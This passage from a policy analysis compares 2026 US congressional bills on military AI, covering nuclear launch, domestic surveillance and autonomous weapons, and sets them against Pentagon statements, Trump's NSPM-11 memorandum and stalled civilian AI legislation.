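In the ChinaTalk interview, Slotkin extended her criticism beyond the military. She compared AI in 2026 to the internet in 1988, when a few people saw what was coming and Congress did too little to prepare. She said a healthy Congress would discuss AI every day, but members were "busy talking about invading Greenland". She wanted people to own their personal data. She was also working on a bill that would let AI speed up veterans' claims but leave a human to decide who gets a benefit or an operation. This would apply the principle of the AI Guardrails Act to health care.

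At that point her plans were still modest. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked what she would do if Democrats won control of Congress in November. She said she would start with bipartisan bills that were nearly ready, on subjects such as housing, deepfakes and online safety, and then turn to oversight of the administration.

She also said the defense bill works better than most legislation because the Senate committee marks it up behind closed doors, where members have no audience to perform for and can trade changes over lunch. The privacy probably helps, but so does the bill's must-pass status.

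General AI legislation had no such advantage. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that neither party had united behind a plan and no bill seemed to have enough support to pass, even though AI companies had just issued dire warnings about the security risks of their most advanced models.

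The broadest bipartisan bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would make large developers publish safety frameworks that address whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran went further. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

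Republican leaders were mostly unwilling to act. Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was more open to acting and was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but he was unsure whether it would gain support. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was one on electricity costs, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless".

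Congress was therefore further behind on civilian AI than on military AI. It had at least required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons, while a basic disclosure duty for AI companies was still only a proposal in the Obernolte-Trahan bill. Congress had already done more on the Pentagon's use of AI than almost anywhere else, which complicates Slotkin's claim that the Pentagon was the place to start. Her choice still made practical sense because the military uses were a matter of life and death and the NDAA offered a way to pass legislation.

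Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and within two days they were pushing for tougher rules on data centers, according to Edwards and Vrabel (2026), in *Future of data centers in question*. In an interview that TIME published on 7 December, Slotkin went much further than she had in June, calling for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centers and selling powerful chips to China. It was the first time she had done so, according to Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*.

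Slotkin had also changed her account of who was to blame. In February she faulted both parties, but now she said, "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing." This is unfair on military AI, because the Republican-led Senate committee had put AI limits in its defense bill in June. Slotkin herself had told NOTUS that their inclusion in the base text was a sign of bipartisan agreement. The charge is closer to the truth on general AI safety, although disagreement among Democrats over state laws had also slowed the Obernolte-Trahan bill.

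Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had reached similar positions much earlier. In late 2025 he became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on data centers, an idea most Democrats rejected when reporters asked about it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). By August 2026 candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses, though the party's likely presidential contenders still avoided endorsing his pause on AI itself. In September he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Gioino (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that he would have a Senate majority behind him in January, but many members of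 that Democratic majority have never supported a pause.

Slotkin's call for a pause is hard to reconcile with her March bill, which opens by endorsing aggressive adoption of AI by the armed forces. The Pentagon buys advanced models from the same companies that would have to stop developing new ones, so a pause would restrict what the military could adopt. The United States could also lose ground to China, as Johnson had argued. Stopping chip sales would reduce that risk by slowing Chinese developers, but only to the extent that they depend on American chips.

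She also proposed a joint committee on AI safety, with members from both parties. Her model was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee civilian and military nuclear technology. That committee had nine members from each chamber, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike most joint committees, it could also send bills to the floor, so members who received classified information could write limits based on it. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics complained that it was too close to the nuclear industry.

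An AI committee would need information from private companies, whereas the atomic committee could learn most of what it needed from a single federal agency. Slotkin touched on this difference in June, when she told ChinaTalk that the government led the way in the 1940s at places like Los Alamos, but that much of today's innovation comes from private companies. Congress would therefore have to give an AI committee subpoena power or pass a law requiring companies to report.

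Other Democrats held similar views. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the coming choice of a majority leader. He said the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and should consider a Select Committee on AI to work alongside the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The Senate could create such a committee by itself, while a joint committee would need the agreement of the House. Unlike a law imposing Slotkin's pause, neither would have to get past Trump's veto.

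## Who backed the bill, and why did other Democrats write their own?

Slotkin introduced S. 4113 alone. The official Senate text names no other senator, and the Senate record still showed no cosponsors in early June. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee the day she introduced it. That referral was still the latest action in the Senate record at the end of August, so the committee had not voted on the bill. The House had no companion bill in June, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB4113*.

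The lack of cosponsors is a weaker sign of failure for Slotkin's bill than it would be for most, because she sits on the committee that writes the NDAA. She could ask the committee's leaders to include her text in the base text or offer it at markup, and neither route requires a cosponsor. Two other Democrats on the committee, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Mark Kelly of Arizona, introduced military AI bills without cosponsors in June, and both later said that the committee's draft included provisions of theirs.

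The empty cosponsor list means no Republican had publicly committed to S. 4113. Slotkin took the expected inclusion of her limits in the defense bill's base text as a sign of bipartisan agreement, but accepting one section of a huge bill is a weaker commitment than cosponsoring the limits. Republicans did sign on to milder measures. Tom Cotton of Arkansas joined Sen. Mark Kelly on a bill that orders the Pentagon to study how AI affects troops' skills, according to *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Kelly's office.

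S. 4113 also seems to have had no formal endorsements from outside groups, though some experts welcomed it. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills had loopholes, but he credited the senators with offering something others could debate and improve. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the Senate committee's draft rather than S. 4113 in Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. Council for a Livable World, Common Defense and Win Without War endorsed a later House bill, according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

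### Five other bills

Four of the other bills appeared in the Senate between 2 and 8 June, just before the committee finished its markup. Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), came first and has the strictest rule on autonomous weapons. Kelly followed on 4 June with the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which deals only with weapons and their oversight. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, introduced similar legislation in the House.

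Senate Democrats introduced two more bills on 8 June. Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, and Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

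The House bill came five weeks later, on 16 July, and its sponsors announced it the next day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) lists Democrats Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee and Michigan Republican Tom Barrett as sponsors. None of the Senate bills had a Republican sponsor when introduced.

| Bill | Sponsors at introduction | Nuclear use | Surveillance | Lethal force | Waiver or sign-off |
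|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin (S. 4113) | 1 Democrat | No AI to carry out a launch | Needs an individualized legal basis | Appropriate human judgment and supervision | Secretary can waive the weapons limit for up to a year at a time |
| Gillibrand (S. 4656) | 1 Democrat | No AI to select targets or carry out a launch | Bans listed kinds of analysis, with exceptions | Bans most fully autonomous weapons | Congress must approve banned weapons; senior officials approve other high-risk uses |
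| Kelly (S. 4682) | 1 Democrat | No rule | No rule | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Test director must certify unsupervised weapons |
| Schiff (S. 4697) | 1 Democrat | A person must stay in the chain of decisions | Location tracking needs a court order or other legal mandate | A designated commander has final control | Three senior officials approve most autonomous weapons, twice |
| Coons-Reed (S. 4707) | 2 Democrats | No AI for the decision to launch | Needs a warrant, unless other law allows it | Appropriate human judgment | One under secretary reviews; committees can object to unsupervised weapons |
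| Beyer (H.R. 9729) | 3 Democrats, 1 Republican | No rule | No rule | Human oversight, approval or a human in the loop | No waiver; missile defenses are exempt |

### Nuclear weapons and surveillance in the other bills

Gillibrand would bar the department from letting AI select nuclear targets, which S. 4113 would allow. Schiff's nuclear clause uses nearly the same wording as the Markey amendment. It would forbid using AI to remove a person from actions that inform or carry out the President's decisions. Those actions include early warning, but software could still interpret radar signals as long as a person stayed involved.

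The Coons-Reed ban on using AI "for the decision to initiate" a launch has the opposite gap from Slotkin's. It would keep AI out of the decision but, read literally, would let AI carry out a launch the President had ordered. Congress could close both gaps by combining the two bills' phrases in one sentence.

The differences on surveillance are larger. Slotkin relies on the undefined phrase "legal basis", while Gillibrand lists what the department could not do with AI: match a person's identity across databases, track movements, map contacts, assign a risk score, build a watchlist, or pick someone out for investigation. The last item has an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorizes, but it is unclear whether the exception also applies to the other five.

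Gillibrand also wrote exceptions for some cases that S. 4113 handles badly. The department could use AI against a specific, credible threat to a base, or to monitor people who had given informed consent, which might cover software that looks for leakers among the department's staff. But her main ban protects only "United States persons" in the country, mostly citizens and permanent residents. Slotkin's bill would protect a foreign student in Ohio, while Gillibrand's usually would not.

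Schiff's bill has the most ambitious privacy rules. The department would need a court order or another legal mandate to use AI to work out where someone in the United States had been, and it could not use AI to buy Americans' personal data from brokers. Any agency that received the resulting data would have to follow the same rules, which S. 4113 does not require.

However, the HALO Act has serious drafting problems. Its ban on using AI to infer anyone's religion, ethnicity or political identity has no geographic limit, so an intelligence analyst could not use AI to work out which faction a militia leader abroad supports. Its exceptions may also cancel much of the protection, because they exempt unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from the whole section on prohibited uses. An unarmed surveillance drone would be exempt, and surveillance software that runs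 without an operator might be too.

The Coons-Reed bill contains Slotkin's phrases "individualized, articulable legal basis" and "regardless of the origin of the data used". It would also require a warrant based on probable cause of a crime, which sounds much stricter than her bill, but the clause exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If a statute already permits the surveillance, the department would not need the warrant. Its lawyers could also argue that buying location data accords with the law because no statute forbids it. The sponsors' one-page summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), describes a ban on "warrantless monitoring" and leaves out the exception. Liang found the committee text based on this bill less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

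### One attack under six bills

The bills differ on lethal force. S. 4113 would probably allow the attack in the earlier example, in which a commander sends 20 drones into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model.

Gillibrand's bill would forbid it. The department could not even develop such a weapon without permission from Congress, because her exceptions cover only semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal systems, and certain defenses, such as those protecting bases and crewed ships from sudden attacks. This is the clearest rule in any of the bills, but it would also require the military to give up the most. The drones would be illegal even if tests showed that they hit fewer civilians than pilots do.

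Under Schiff's bill, the attack could go ahead, with one commander legally accountable for it and records detailed enough for a later review. But if the enemy jammed the radio link, the drones would arguably have to hold their fire, since nobody had selected the individual tanks. Under S. 4113, whether they could fire in that situation would depend on the meaning of "appropriate" supervision.

Kelly would require commanders to be able to understand, supervise and stop the weapon. He weakened this requirement with the phrases "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design", which would let the department argue that a drone built to operate alone needs no link to an operator. His stronger idea would have the director of operational test and evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent testing office, certify unsupervised weapons before the military fields them.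 The tests would have to include jamming and attempts to deceive the system. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

Kelly also proposed a central database of failures and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. If one of the drones targeted a bus and an operator stopped it in time, the operator would have to report the incident even though nobody was hurt. Such reports could reveal a software fault before it kills anyone, but S. 4113 does not require them.

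The Coons-Reed bill would make it department policy to "maximize uses" of AI. Operators would have to monitor the drones consistently and be able to shut them down. The bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that critics of S. 4113 found too vague, but its two levels describe how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed and do not specify how much judgment a person must exercise.

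After Gillibrand's, Beyer's bill would probably be the hardest to reconcile with the attack. The House text says that for five years after enactment, someone would have to verify "any target" with a source or data that did not come exclusively from AI. Nobody could do that for tanks that the drones find on their own, unless an earlier intelligence report on the valley counted. The rule would also apply when AI only recommends targets, which S. 4113 does not restrict. After the five years, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses. Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, although Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* described the bill as ensuring that humans make the final decision.

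### Who could approve an exception?

Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive the weapons limit and then tell Congress. Under Gillibrand's bill, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission before the department could field it, and the permission would expire after three years.

Gillibrand included a fast track for the resolution in the Senate. If the Armed Services Committee did not act within 20 days, it would lose control of the resolution. Senate debate would be limited to 10 hours, so supporters would need a simple majority instead of 60 votes. The bill has no matching rule to force a vote on the House floor, where the majority's leaders could decline to bring up the resolution.

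Coons and Reed took a middle position on weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable than approved alternatives that are constantly supervised, and then notify the defense committees. If none of them objected within 30 days, the weapon would be exempt from the bill's oversight and review rules, though not from its ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment. This safety test is stricter than Slotkin's, which requires only that the weapon make no more errors than trained people. Coons and Reed's own summary suggests a weaker test than their bill contains, describing reliability "comparable to manned systems".

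The committee objection might not be binding. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A single committee's objection does not meet that requirement, so the Pentagon could treat it as advice. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids this problem because it would have to pass both chambers and go to the President.

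The Coons-Reed bill would also concentrate power inside the department. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must agree at each stage. Coons and Reed would give both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary, Emil Michael, could also waive the updated legal review in a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The bill allows a temporary waiver "for longer than one year", which is probably a slip for "no longer than". But each approval would expire after three years, so the department would have to review older weapons again, which S. 4113 does not require.

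### Is it misleading to call this a prohibition?

Michael's authority also prompted the sharpest criticism of these bills. Roberto González, the anthropologist who called Slotkin's wording a loophole, told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the bills would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. He asked why Congress should pass a law that would let an official like Michael approve "high consequence" uses, such as support for lethal targeting or nuclear command.

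The article covers both Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills, but this objection is about Gillibrand's. Her bill has the category of "high-consequence" uses, and the article quotes him before it discusses Slotkin's bill, S. 4113.

González is right about the part of Gillibrand's bill that sets up a licensing system. After testing and a legal review, an under secretary could approve AI that recommends whom to kill or supports a cyberattack. The department would normally have to tell Congress 15 days before it first deployed that category of AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

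He is wrong about nuclear launches and most fully autonomous weapons. The bill forbids both in a separate section that no under secretary can waive. Gillibrand's drafters created some confusion by also listing nuclear targeting and launch among the uses that need approval. A department lawyer could ask why Congress would set up an approval process for something it had banned, but the flat ban would probably prevail.

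Responsible Statecraft printed no reply to González from either senator. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, comes closest to answering him, since it had already separated an "absolute prohibition" on nuclear uses from high-risk uses that need written approval. Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association defended the approval process in the Responsible Statecraft article, saying Congress should make the Pentagon explain and justify new AI tools in nuclear matters.

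### Why not join Slotkin?

No sponsor publicly explained why they wrote a new bill instead of cosponsoring S. 4113. The press releases from Gillibrand, Kelly, Coons and Jacobs do not mention it. The sponsors explained only why they thought a law was necessary. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026), Coons objected to the Pentagon's threats against AI companies, which he said would discourage them from working with the government. Schiff said the "past few months" had shown an urgent need for guardrails, Gizmodo reported.

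The bills differ on policy, and a senator who wants Congress to vote on each new autonomous weapon has a good reason not to cosponsor one that lets the Secretary decide. But a senator who disagreed with one clause could also have cosponsored S. 4113 and proposed a change, so the differences between the texts do not establish why anyone wrote a separate bill. Coons and Reed had the seniority to negotiate with Republicans, which may help explain why the committee built on their text, but there is no evidence that they wrote their own bill because of their rank. There is also no evidence that senators wrote separate bills for publicity. Kelly and Gillibrand both publicized their provisions in the committee's draft, as members of Congress routinely do, and neither voted for the defense bill in committee. Both objected partly to its cost, according to *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense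 Bill* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) and *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

Gillibrand's office confirmed that she would offer parts of her bill as amendments to the NDAA, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). She did not need colleagues to unite behind one stand-alone bill for this, because the committee could take sections from different senators.

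## How did the White House, the Pentagon and Republicans in Congress respond?

The Independent, NOTUS and Responsible Statecraft reported on S. 4113 without quoting any White House or Pentagon officials or Republican lawmakers on what the bill would do. Evidence of their views comes mostly from their general statements about military AI and from Trump's and Hegseth's orders. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, matters most because it covers two of the bill's three subjects, autonomous weapons and surveillance.

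### The Pentagon's February statement

The Independent reported in March that the Pentagon insisted it already complied with the limits in Slotkin's bill, S. 4113. The evidence was a post on X that Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, wrote in February, when the department was arguing with Anthropic and the bill did not yet exist.

Even as a reply to the bill, Parnell's statement would be incomplete. He did not mention nuclear weapons. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, but the bill would also restrict tracking a single person and protect foreigners in the United States. On weapons, he ruled out only those operating "without human involvement". A commander who sends drones into a valley to find and destroy tanks is involved, even if the drones then operate alone for two hours.

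In the summer, an unnamed defense official made a broader claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, citing Directive 3000.09 to say that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions." But the directive does not require this. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for a person to approve each engagement, while one with a human "on the loop" attacks by itself unless a person stops it. The directive allows both, and it also allows weapons that nobody supervises after launch if they pass its reviews.

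The official may have meant only that a person decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result, since the same statement placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command. That would be a weaker assurance, because an operator can be responsible for a strike that nobody had a chance to stop.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the American campaign against Iran, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to The Independent. This promise goes further than the directive, and as a rule for every weapon it would be stricter than S. 4113. But Cooper was describing how his forces were using AI in one war, and commanders in the next one could use it differently.

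The same war showed that a person can approve the wrong target. A strike, likely by the United States, leveled a girls' primary school and killed at least 175 people, The Independent reported. According to NOTUS, the military had labeled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date. Neither the directive nor Slotkin's bill would do much to prevent such mistakes.

### Hegseth and Michael on who should set limits

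At a SpaceX event in January, Hegseth said the department would judge AI models by whether they were accurate and relevant to the mission, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", NOTUS reported. When he met Amodei in February, he compared Anthropic to the missile maker Raytheon, which does not tell the military how to use its missiles. He said those decisions belonged to government officials, not corporate executives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

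This argument is against limits set by companies, and it does not work against S. 4113. Congress is part of the government, and the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. A statute would also be a legal constraint rather than an ideological one, since it would change which applications are lawful. Hegseth may have meant that only the executive branch should decide, but the Raytheon comparison gives no reason to exclude Congress.

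His argument about speed is a more serious objection to the bill. He wrote in his January strategy memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Basumallik and colleagues note. Alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. At SpaceX he also complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The two rounds of senior review in Directive 3000.09 are such a cycle, and S. 4113 would make them a legal requirement.

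The bill would delay some projects more than others. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to NPR, and the reviews apply only to autonomous weapons that the directive does not exempt. A tool that predicts when a truck will break down could go into service as fast as before. The delay would fall on weapons that choose their own targets, where imperfect alignment can kill the wrong people. Hegseth's trade-off is easiest to defend for software whose mistakes are easy to correct.

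Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, has "staunchly advocated" for military uses of AI, according to Responsible Statecraft. In May he told a New York Times reporter that Anthropic deserved what it got. He also faulted the Pentagon for relying too much on one AI supplier, even one whose products seemed ahead of its competitors'. Asked whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the department's favor, he said, "not at the Department of War."

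Michael, like Hegseth, complained about suppliers. Senior officials told the Times that Anthropic had first presented them with 25 pages of restrictions, which months of argument reduced to two. A statute could spare the department some of this bargaining, because a company worried about surveillance could rely on the law instead of asking for a contract clause. But S. 4113 would not stop a company from asking for more than the law required.

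### Caution from a commander and the Vice President

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, was more cautious than Hegseth. At a conference in the spring, he said American troops "have to be very careful" about using AI. He said AI could identify possible targets, but people needed confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to NOTUS.

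Bradley's test resembles the "commander intent" test for waivers in S. 4113, though he was talking about AI in combat and not about any bill. He did not say how much confidence was enough or who should judge it, the two questions on which a statute and a department policy would differ.

Vice President JD Vance made a similar appeal in late May, when he asked Air Force Academy graduates to "be jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare." No one else at the top of the administration came as close to Slotkin's concern, but Vance asked for personal restraint and did not propose a rule. If senior officials approve a weapon that picks its own targets, the lieutenant who launches it cannot insist on picking them. A legal limit would apply to the officials who make that decision at the design stage.

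### What Trump ordered in NSPM-11

Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June, the day the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the dispute with Anthropic, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Much of the memorandum concerns suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that the military depends on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers within 30 days.

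Trump's memorandum does not require other agencies to insist on "all lawful uses", Hegseth's main demand, or to label uncooperative firms a supply chain risk, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum's effect would depend on how officials wrote the policy into individual contracts.

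On surveillance, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It covers more agencies than Slotkin's bill, including the CIA and the FBI's national security work, but adds very little to existing prohibitions. The memorandum would let the analyst in the earlier example use AI and purchased phone data to list people near a protest if existing law lets the department buy and search the data and a superior has authorized the project. Slotkin's bill would require a legal reason for watching those particular people.

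The memorandum sets no limit of its own on weapons and leaves the subject to the rewrite of Directive 3000.09. It does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it "as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link. But "as needed" allows a looser reading, much as "appropriate" does in Slotkin's bill.

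The public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could cover them. The public text also rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 policy on AI in national security, and its accompanying guidance. A framework that Biden's White House issued alongside that policy had forbidden agencies to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to remove the human from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. These prohibitions closely resembled two of Slotkin's limits, and they lost their force less than two years after Biden approved them. Trump ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could restore them.

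Two former defense officials were not alarmed. Shanahan did not see "a dramatic break" and approved of the emphasis on testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden policies as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". His view carries weight because Trump was criticizing his work. But he was judging the memorandum as a whole, and both men said or implied that much would depend on how the department revised its rules.

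Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer, credits the memorandum with treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. But the memorandum did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what the military may do with AI. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen argues that the authority belongs with Congress.

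### Did Hegseth rewrite the directive?

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of Directive 3000.09. Trump's order gave little detail about what should change. The new version had to account for rapid advances in AI, respect the chain of command, follow the rest of the memorandum, and be reviewed every year. The rest of the memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI systems rigorously, so Hegseth could have cited it to justify either a looser directive or a stricter one.

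One good reason to update the directive was that the department wrote the 2023 version shortly after the release of ChatGPT, before AI's rapid growth, as Shanahan pointed out. He thought three months was enough for modest changes but too short to do a sweeping overhaul properly. Technology companies would be waiting with "a lot of fingers crossed", he told Breaking Defense. Horowitz, whom the department had asked to update the directive in 2022, said it was sensible to revise policy as technology changed, and that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies.

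Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried. He feared that the department would rush, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. He wrote to Hegseth asking what the department was considering for the new version. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS reported on the letter about a week later.

As of early December, it was unconfirmed whether Hegseth had issued the rewrite, so any changes it made are unknown. If he met the deadline, the department should have briefed the defense committees on the details by 3 October under the 30-day briefing rule, though it could have done so in private.

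Meanwhile, Hegseth was preparing to use many more of the weapons the directive covers. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

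Congress must authorize a new command of this type, which gives lawmakers some leverage. They could approve the command on the condition that its weapons follow the 2023 reviews. But the officials in charge of the project wrote that if legislation was "not forthcoming", Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had. Vincent reported that the officials planned to discuss the authority they wanted with Congress by the end of December.

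The uncertainty over the directive affects how Congress should write a limit. Nguyen wants lawmakers to put the revised rules into law "once issued". This would keep the law up to date, but it would also make Hegseth's changes permanent, including the removal of any safeguards. Slotkin's bill would keep the 2023 version as a minimum. The two approaches would have similar results if the revision mostly added tests for newer AI, but only Slotkin's would restore a round of review if the revision had dropped one.

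### If the Pentagon already complies, why pass a law?

The Pentagon's assurances suggest an argument against S. 4113 that has some merit, though no official made it in the coverage of the bill. If the department already keeps people in charge of weapons and does not spy on Americans, a new law would add paperwork and legal risk without changing what the department does. Vague wording would make these problems worse. Department lawyers might delay a harmless system, such as the AI cameras at the gate of a base, while they worked out whether the surveillance ban covered it.

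The usual answer is that a policy can change overnight, and Biden's nuclear rule is a good example. His White House issued the framework containing it in October 2024. Two months later, Congress put its own policy on AI and nuclear orders into the fiscal 2025 defense act. Trump canceled Biden's framework with a memorandum, but he could not rescind the act by himself, so Congress's policy, though weak, is still law.

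The administration changed course quickly on other AI rules in 2026. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model, including some of the engineers who had built it, and two weeks later it lifted the ban without a public explanation. In July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September, but within a month it said they could wait, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Quick reversals can help correct mistaken rules, but they are less reassuring when the rules protect people from surveillance or unsupervised weapons.

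Rewriting a policy does not necessarily weaken it, and Horowitz trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still told NOTUS that a law on the human role in using force was "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference". One can therefore support a statute without expecting the worst of Hegseth. It would provide protection in case the policy is weakened, and it should place little burden on a department that already complies, apart from the problems that vague wording causes.

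There is also some doubt about how closely the department follows its own policies. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 AI weapons and tools under development for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. The GAO surveyed one official from each project about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

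Four of the 10 said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some of the projects were at an early stage, according to NPR.

The survey shows that headquarters can have a sound policy that some of the people building weapons do not apply. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common this problem is. The results also do not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, which is a separate and more binding policy. Alissa Czyz, the director of the GAO review, stressed that the 2021 principles came in a memo and were not rules.

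Part of the reason is staffing. The office that helps teach the principles had permission in 2023 to hire 10 people but had filled three posts by February 2026. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations on staffing and oversight but had not carried them out by 22 October.

A statute alone would not solve this. S. 4113 provides no money for reviewers and no penalties for skipping review, so a program manager with no one to ask could overlook the law as easily as the memo. But the law would give Congress's investigators a firmer basis for criticism, because they could report a violation instead of a failure to follow advice.

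### Republicans in Congress

Republican lawmakers were more open to rules for the military than to rules for the AI industry. Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted AI limits in the base text of its defense bill, and Tom Barrett of Michigan had joined three Democrats on a House bill. These were different bills, so supporting them was not an endorsement of S. 4113.

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS his main worry was that lawmakers create an AI policy and find "six months later it's outdated because of new innovations". He also wanted any discussion of limits to include what adversaries were doing, because the United States would have to respond to their new weapons.

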